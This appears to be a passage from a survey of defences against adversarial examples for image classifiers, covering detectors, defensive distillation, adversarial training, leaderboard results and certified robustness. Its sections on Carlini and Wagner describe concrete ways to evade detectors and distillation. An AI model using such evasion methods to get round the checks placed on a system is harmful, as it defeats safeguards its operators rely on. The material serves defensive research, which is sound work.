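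The comparison adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, giving a score between 0 and 2. Suppose a network with three classes gives an ordinary photograph the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and gives the squeezed version 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. The score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. An adversarial version of the photograph gets 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, but after squeezing it gets 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, close to the probabilities for the ordinary photograph. Its score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.60. With the threshold of about 1.14 used for CIFAR-10, the detector would flag the adversarial image and accept the ordinary one.

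Different attacks need different ways of squeezing. On MNIST, one-bit rounding reversed every example from one attack that makes limited changes to many pixels, but none from an attack that makes large changes to a few. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, works better against the second kind. Xu and colleagues therefore squeeze each image in several ways and use the highest score. They set the threshold using only legitimate images, so that no more than 5% of those images score above it.

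The resulting detector caught 98.15% of successful attacks on MNIST overall and flagged 3.98% of legitimate images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 84.53% and flagged 4.93%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 85.94% and 8.33%. However, on CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 20.8% of successful examples from the fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack in the test. Xu and colleagues suspect that its perturbations were too large for gentle squeezing to remove.

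### Rebuilding the input with an autoencoder

MagNet's detectors rely on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and then reproduce it. Meng and Chen train it only on normal images. It learns the regularities of those images, so it should reproduce a new normal image well and an unusual one badly. The first kind of detector measures the difference between the input x and the reproduction ae(x):

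E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

If the difference exceeds a threshold, MagNet rejects the input. As in feature squeezing, the designer sets the threshold using only normal images. For MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of the normal images in their validation set.

A small perturbation may cause only a small reconstruction error. The second kind of detector therefore runs the classifier on both the input x and its reconstruction ae(x) and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This is similar to feature squeezing, except that a trained network simplifies the input. Inputs that pass every detector go through a "reformer", which cleans them before classification.

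Meng and Chen counted MagNet as successful against an adversarial example if it either rejected the example or led the classifier to the right label. By this measure, it succeeded against more than 99% of examples from nine of the ten attacks they ran on MNIST, and 92.0% from the tenth. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 76.3% to 100%. With MagNet, accuracy on normal images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

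Xu and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors without the reformer and set the threshold for their own method, feature squeezing, to produce the same number of false alarms. On MNIST, with false alarms on 0.40% of legitimate images, MagNet caught 95.61% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 1.28%, MagNet caught 50.46% and feature squeezing caught 61.88%. These results are much weaker than either method's headline figures.

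The designs differ in how well they fit the advocates' case. Some can work with a classifier that the user cannot open, and others cannot:

| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Needs adversarial examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Nothing at run time | Yes |
| Built-in network (Metzen and colleagues) | Access to an inner layer | Yes |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Retraining | Yes |
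| Kernel density with dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Access to the last hidden layer, and dropout | Yes, to combine the two measures |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | Output probabilities for several versions of each input | No |
| MagNet's detectors (Meng and Chen) | Output probabilities, or nothing for the reconstruction test | No |

### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

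Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. The ten included the three trained on adversarial examples and both of Feinman and colleagues' measures, but not feature squeezing or MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but not its parameters, and so has to attack a substitute.

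Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2, that gives an image a wrong label of the attacker's choice. It was the strongest method available. Six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

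Kernel density detection worked well on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from. The detectors with an extra class or a separate network also worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks, though no one had claimed that either design would work there.

To attack with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single network. Suppose a classifier produces a raw score for each of N classes, and a detector produces a score D that is positive when it judges the input adversarial. The merged network keeps the N scores and adds one more:

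score of the extra class = (D + 1) × (the highest of the N scores)

If the highest class score is 7 and the detector's output D is 0.5, the extra class scores 10.5, so the merged network labels the input adversarial. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 3.5 and the network chooses the ordinary label. An attack that makes the merged network choose a particular ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The attacker can use existing methods because the merged network is itself a classifier.

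The table compares the average change that an attacker needed with and without the detector.

| Detector and data | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge: average ℓ2 change, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Built-in network, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
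| Kernel density, MNIST | Detects the attack | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The informed attacks succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against dropout uncertainty. The built-in network forced attackers to make changes 34% larger, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Kernel density and dropout forced changes on MNIST large enough for people to begin to notice.

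On CIFAR-10, dropout made the change needed to evade the detector about five times larger, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one in the study that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for later work.

Dropout also showed how easily a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the merged network, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced the failure to their own method, which was poorly suited to the scale of the uncertainty measure. They then succeeded by sampling several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looking for a change that fooled all of them.

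Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a quirk of the MNIST data. They found that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones in their last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to the image border, where ordinary MNIST digits almost always have zeros and the attacks had put small values. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10.

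The limited-knowledge attacker was nearly as successful. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one network with an extra class on each half, and attacked the second network with examples built against the first. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, and needed changes only 4% larger.

Carlini and Wagner give later designers specific advice:

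- Test with the strongest known iterative attacks. The fast gradient sign method can serve as a first check but is not enough.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it, by combining the classifier and the detector in one function and attacking that.
- Report detections and false alarms separately, including the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean inputs raise an alarm.
- Use more than MNIST, because several detectors that worked there were useless on CIFAR-10.
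- Release the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not.

The study covers an early group of detectors, so it cannot show that every detector must fail. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The study still undermines the advocates' intuition about the data manifold, since an informed attacker could find altered images that each detector accepted as normal. A later proof links the difficulty of detection to that of correct classification.

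### Informed attacks on other detectors

Some designers had tested their detectors against informed attackers. Metzen and colleagues gave an attacker access to the detector's gradient and let it balance fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. At some settings, the detector did hardly better than chance while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. A new detector trained against this kind of attacker kept its accuracy above 70%. But the budget was only 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so the test didn't show what would happen with larger changes.

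He and colleagues had reported a 100% success rate for an attack on an early version of feature squeezing. The attack penalises differences between the model's outputs before and after squeezing. Xu and colleagues tried it against their final MNIST detector, where it succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, and 44% and 24% of the time in two tests that required a specific label. Many of the images were visibly distorted, and when Xu and colleagues capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, success fell to 1% or less.

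Varying the rounding cutoff at random reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with larger distortions.

Xu and colleagues concluded that feature squeezing "is not immune to adversarial adaptation" but makes the attacker's task harder. Their evidence supported the second claim only for one attack on MNIST, the simplest dataset. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon reported that existing attacks at stronger settings readily got past the joint detector with little visible distortion, so the MNIST test had mainly shown that one attack was weak.

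Meng and Chen conceded from the start that MagNet could not withstand an attacker who knew its parameters. They claimed it was robust against a "grey-box" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) examined this claim and rejected it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites a further weakness that an attacker can exploit without any knowledge of MagNet. The defence is less effective against attacks that limit the total size of the changes to an image, a distance measure that Meng and Chen had not tested.

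Later designers tried to get more information from the network. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a design that places a detector on every hidden layer and combines their outputs. Its average accuracies across four attacks were 92.74% and 90.53% on two datasets. Like Metzen and colleagues' accuracy figures, these do not separate missed attacks from false alarms, and the design requires access to all the layers.

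*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) bypasses a detector that adds random noise to an input and measures how the network's scores change. It then proposes replacing that detector with a small network trained on the scores with and without noise. The choice is surprising because Carlini and Wagner had found that detectors built from neural networks were the easiest to defeat.

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) suggests that distance-based detectors fail because the internal representations of clean and adversarial images overlap in an ordinary classifier, so no distance threshold can separate them. The paper proposes a training method that pushes the two groups apart, and reports that it detects attacks effectively even when the attacker knows the detector. If the result holds, it supports detection as a goal but weakens the original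 case for it, because the owner has to train the network specifically for detection.

### How many alarms are real

Even if attackers never learn to evade a detector, most of its alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate inputs. It will catch 95 attacks but also flag 49,995 legitimate inputs, so only about one in 527 alarms will be real.

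The same detector would look excellent in a typical laboratory test, where half the images are adversarial. With 100 adversarial and 100 clean images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The table applies Xu and colleagues' reported figures to the same million inputs.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Legitimate inputs flagged | Real alarms |
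|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, 4.93% false alarms | 85 | 49,295 | 1 in 584 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, 1.28% false alarms | 62 | 12,799 | 1 in 208 |
| MagNet's detectors, MNIST, 0.40% false alarms | 96 | 4,000 | 1 in 43 |

A detector that catches 95% of adversarial inputs could flag only about one legitimate input in 10,500 if half its alarms are to be real. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on about 500 legitimate MNIST images, and even flagging none of them would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 0.6%.

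How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff spent two minutes on each of the 50,090 alarms, they would need about 1,670 hours to find 95 attacks. If the user only has to take another photograph, the same number of alarms may be tolerable. A drone that returned to base at every alarm would be useless, because at ten images a second and a 5% false-alarm rate it would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

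Carlini and colleagues conclude that even a small loss of accuracy on clean data may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors on adversarial inputs do little harm. The loss is easier to justify when attacks are common or a single success would be disastrous. The attacker also partly controls the share of adversarial inputs, and can send as many as the service accepts.

An operator also cannot assume that the false-alarm rate measured in development will hold in use. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector of adversarial inputs for particle physics, trained only on simulated collisions, some of them adversarial. It was then tested on real collisions recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, all of which were treated as clean. With strict thresholds, the detector accepted only around 80% of these events, so about a fifth raised false alarms.

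## The case for hardening the network before deployment

The designer of a hardened network tries to make it label inputs correctly even when an attacker has altered them. The network returns a label for every input, which suits systems such as driverless cars that cannot refuse an input, and its operator has no alarms to investigate.

A hardened network has no separate filter for an attacker to evade. Attackers can still target the network itself, but its designer has usually attacked it many times during training. For some networks, the designer can also prove that no change to a given input within a set size limit alters the predicted label.

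Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) add in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that a defence that slows the network down does so on every input, whereas extra training takes a fixed amount of time. They also wanted a defence that left the architecture unchanged and kept accuracy high on clean inputs. Their proposal, defensive distillation, met all these conditions and seemed to stop nearly every attack.

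### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Engineers first used distillation to compress networks by training a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size and used the method to improve robustness.

The last layer of a classifier turns one raw score per class, called a logit, into probabilities. With logits z and a "temperature" T, the probability of class i is:

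pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature flattens a network's output probabilities without changing their order. For example, suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 5, 2 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. At a temperature of 100, they are 0.342, 0.332 and 0.326.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
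2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. For a badly written 7, the first network might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to produce a smoother function, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

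To test the idea, they took 100 images from each of two datasets and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. Their attack made large changes to a few pixels, altering up to 112 input values per image. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
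| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), a follow-up paper, reported that the method also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

In the original work, distillation also raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images for which the average gradient an attacker would use was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰, from eight to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but the tiny gradients were a side effect of the change in temperature.

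Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain how this happens. Suppose the second network has to produce the probabilities 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 while training at a temperature of 100. Since the formula divides every logit by 100, the network learns logits of 500, 200 and 0. At run time the temperature is 1, and the second class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. 32-bit arithmetic can't store positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. In their test, distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482.

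An attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the logits by 100 first. In the example, this restores the values 5, 2 and 0, and the gradient comes back. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made this change and two smaller ones to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network give 96.4% of MNIST images the attacker's chosen wrong label. It changed 4.7% of the pixels on average (about 37), far below the limit of 112 in the original test.

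Carlini and Wagner's longer paper introduced three attacks, one for each of the distances ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. On MNIST, distillation raised the average ℓ2 change an attacker needed from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, still a small change. They also built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and found that these fooled the distilled one, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients.

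For reasons that remained unexplained, the fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature. A defender who had relied on that attack for testing would have kept trusting a defence that other attacks beat every time.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training itself. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as one formula:

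minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss the most for a given network and image x. The outer minimisation is the designer's problem of finding parameters θ that keep even this worst loss low. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximisation.

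If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. In practice nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so training uses the strongest attack it can afford. The method of Mądry and colleagues repeats the following loop, with the settings they used on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.
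3. Run projected gradient descent against the current network for seven steps of size 2.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and keep the original labels.

The designer has to run the attack again for every batch, because each adjustment changes the network's weaknesses. A fixed collection of adversarial examples would soon be out of date.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, even though an attacker would respond to the new parameters. Danskin's theorem shows that this still moves the parameters in the right direction if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

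They also found that hardened networks have to be larger. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point becomes the centre of a small square containing every input the attacker could reach from it, the line may cut through some of the squares. Separating whole squares takes a more winding boundary, and a network needs more capacity to represent it, so they made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider than the standard design.

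### Why one-step attacks mislead in training

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the fast gradient sign method had no robustness to projected gradient descent, except against small perturbations. Designers have long been tempted to train on the fast gradient sign method because projected gradient descent is slow.

Training on a one-step attack can fail because of the shape of the loss. Suppose a network has a single input with the value 0.50, and the attack budget is 0.08. The loss is 1.0 at 0.50, climbs to 3.0 at 0.54 and drops to 0.2 at 0.58. Because the loss rises to the right of 0.50, the one-step attack moves the input the full distance to 0.58, where the loss is low. An attacker who takes steps of 0.02 stops at 0.54 and succeeds. Training on the one-step attack encourages the network to develop such a bump, because the bump keeps the training loss low. At small budgets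 the loss is nearly straight between the original input and the edge of the budget, so one step is enough.

Researchers now call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which clean accuracy stays high while robust accuracy falls to almost nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one-step training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With a budget of 2 in training and testing, the network reached 90.81% clean and 74.72% robust accuracy. With a budget of 12, clean accuracy was still 80.23%, but robust accuracy was 0.00%.

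A developer who tested such a network only with the attack used to train it would see nothing wrong. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only the fast gradient sign method and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. That figure cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

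One-step training still attracts researchers because it takes little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports the most recent results, for a method that collapsed in half of its runs until its designers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Only a multi-step method did better in the comparison, and it used several times as much compute.

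### Hardening the classifier with 100 inputs

For a linear classifier, the worst case needs no search. The attacker moves each input against its weight by ε, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case score = score − ε × Σ|wᵢ|

In the earlier example, a budget of 0.06 takes the score from 0.5 to −0.1.

Now suppose the designer can also use a much stronger input, which is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class but has the wrong sign in 10% of cases. The 100 weak inputs are always 0.05 for the positive class and −0.05 for the negative class. A network trained in the ordinary way can rely on the weak inputs and classify every clean example correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 then fools it every time.

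Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst-case score, so the value of each input depends on what it adds to the score after the attack. For a positive example, one unit of weight on a weak input adds 0.05 to the score, but the attacker can subtract 0.06, for a net loss of 0.01. One unit on the strong input adds 0.94 after the attack when the input's sign is right and subtracts 1.06 when it is wrong. The sign is right 90% of the time, so the average gain is 0.74. The same holds for negative examples with the signs reversed, so training moves weight from the weak inputs to the strong one.

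| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each weak input | 100% | 0% |
| 1 on the strong input | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 on each weak input, 0.2 on the strong one | 100% | 90% |

Hardening lowers the clean accuracy of the classifier in the second row by ten points, but the attack does not reduce its accuracy further, because the attacker can only lower a score of 1 to 0.94.

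The third row keeps both advantages. On an example where the strong input is right, the score is 0.7 and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.612, so it stays just above zero. Adversarial training does not choose this solution because it favours a wide margin, and any weight on the weak inputs narrows the margin. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the training objective, and a better objective could recover it.

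At a budget of 0.1, the compromise is no longer possible. If each weak input has a weight of 0.1, the strong input needs a weight above 0.56 for the network to withstand the attack, but below 0.5 for the weak inputs to outweigh it when it is wrong. No weight meets both conditions, so the designer has to choose between clean and robust accuracy.

Image networks seem to have a similar trade-off. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

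### The record on CIFAR-10

Comparing hardened networks requires a common test. Most researchers use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that nobody can weaken the test by choosing poor settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks as two versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack. The first three use gradients. Square Attack only sends inputs and reads outputs, so a network gains nothing against it by hiding its gradients.

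RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened networks, uses AutoAttack to test its entries. The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, which is the earlier budget expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. All the networks are WideResNets, a family of image networks named by their depth and width.

| Year | Training | Depth and width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
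| | Ordinary training | 28, 10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 34, 10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled data | 28, 10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | With extra data, larger network | 70, 16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | With 50 million generated images | 70, 16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With 300 million generated images | 94, 16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

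The 2024 network still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

Extra data explains much of the progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those images without resisting attacks on new ones. When the project behind the 2020 entry trained the same architecture without extra data, robust accuracy was almost nine points lower, at 57.14%, and clean accuracy was also lower, at 85.29%. Because few real images are available, later projects used generative models to produce millions of similar ones.

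Larger networks are also more robust, although the gains shrink as size increases. In 2021, one project trained networks of four sizes with the same million generated images. Robust accuracy rose with size, from 56.66% for the smallest network to 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%.

The holders of the record studied both effects together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

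loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither changes E. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

The formula suggested that the previous best network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images, using the same total computation. It scored 71.59%, about one point higher than the previous best. Their record network used more computation.

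Even with perfect generated images and no limit on size, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 altered test images that still fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer showed the original class. Some were ambiguous, and others clearly showed something else.

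These images violate the assumption in the definition of an adversarial example that a change within the budget never alters the right answer. If the human labellers had got every other image right, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but the study had only three human participants, all from the team that made the prediction. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

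The best network still fails on about a fifth of the images that people can label, even though the dataset is small and the network's designers knew the attack budget in advance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

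AutoAttack can also overrate a network, because it uses the same settings against every defence. One entry adds an extra operation to the record network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the record network's score without the operation. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore shows the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack figure. Four of the published defences on the list score below 2%, so a network described as hardened may still be easy to attack.

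How much clean accuracy a network loses through hardening depends on the comparison. The record network's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the leaderboard. But the ordinary network was trained without generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which is about six points higher than the record network's. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, warns that comparisons with the most accurate ordinary models mix the effect of adversarial training with that of a different architecture. A fair measurement would train the same network on the same data with and without adversarial training.

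### Proof by searching every case

Every robust accuracy in the table above is only an upper bound on the true value. Verification can give a lower bound, but proofs are hard to find for deep networks.

The difficulty comes from the network's units. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier has determined which case applies to each unit, it can treat the whole network as linear, and the proof is as easy as the one for the classifier with 100 inputs.

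A small example network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its score is 1.5 − a − b. If x ≥ 0, b is zero and the score is 1.5 − x. If x < 0, a is zero and the score is 1.5 + x. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so it stays positive and no attack can change the class.

Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs there may be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear conditions. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily allows ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs, then corrects the mismatches as it runs. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary.

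*Reluplex* (2017) reports that its exact search method handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and tests it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Those networks have a few hundred units, whereas the record-holding networks on CIFAR-10 have hundreds of millions of parameters. Exact search suits small networks that perform critical tasks, but it is infeasible for large image networks.

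A verifier can save time by working with ranges instead of cases. In the small network above, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, the score could be as low as 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The network is still safe because a and b are never large together, but the ranges don't include that information. These errors build up from layer to layer, so designers train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which limits what it can learn.

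One entry on RobustBench shows how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for provable robustness. Its designers can prove that 32.24% of test images keep their correct label under any change within the budget, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. No entry in the earlier table can match this precision. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training without a proof now gives more than twice the robust and clean accuracy.

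### Proof by majority vote

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The proof of robustness doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the method works for networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every input value.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any alteration whose ℓ2 size is below the radius:

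R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The classifier with 100 inputs shows why the formula works. Its score is 0.5, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 to every input gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5, because the square root of 100 × 0.1² is 1. The score is therefore one standard deviation above zero, and 84% of noisy copies get the positive label. With p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the formula gives a radius of 0.5. The certificate is exact, since the smallest successful attack lowers each input by just over 0.05, an ℓ2 change of just over 0.5.

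A linear classifier loses votes as fast as possible for an alteration of a given size when the input moves straight towards its boundary. A deep network with the same vote shares may lose them more slowly, but it provably cannot lose them faster. The method therefore needs only the votes and no knowledge of the network.

The guarantee is limited in practice because the system has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the sample establishes with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5, this supports a radius of 0.75. At the same σ, a radius of 1.9 requires 100,000 copies that all get the same label.

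The radius is also measured in ℓ2, while most of the results above use ℓ∞. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.74. For the radius to cover this change with σ = 0.5, the winning label would need about 99.97% of the votes. More noise enlarges the radius for the same share of votes, but it also hides details that the network needs, so the winning label's share falls.

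Randomised smoothing combines features of reactive and proactive defences. Arce and colleagues class it as reactive because the vote takes place at run time. But an ordinary network makes many mistakes on noisy images, which leaves its votes too divided to certify much, so designers usually train the network on noisy images first, which is a form of hardening. When the vote is too close to call, the standard procedure returns no label, so the system refuses some inputs, as a detector does.

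## Cleaning inputs before classification

Input cleaning alters every input before classification to remove or weaken any adversarial perturbation, so it does not need to detect which inputs are adversarial. Some surveys class it as reactive because it works at run time and leaves the classifier unchanged, while others class it as proactive because it aims at a correct label. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) say that their method, *Defense-GAN*, works with any classifier and assumes nothing about how an attacker makes adversarial examples.

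Cleaning must disrupt a perturbation without removing details the classifier needs. Designers have tried increasingly complex ways to achieve this.

### From image processing to generative models

The simplest cleaning methods use ordinary image processing. Bit-depth reduction, used in feature squeezing, rounds pixel values, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Guo and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, along with cropping and rescaling and two methods of their own. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps, and the other rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The best of the five kept accuracy above 60% under their strongest attack.

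Xie and colleagues resized each image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and an attacker cannot know which one the system will use. Their strongest attack targeted a small set of these combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They judged it computationally impossible to target a much larger set.

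Other cleaning methods learn what ordinary images look like. A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct original images from copies with added noise. MagNet's reformer uses an autoencoder in a similar way, passing the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the input. The reconstruction should lose much of the perturbation, but nothing limits how much it can differ from the input.

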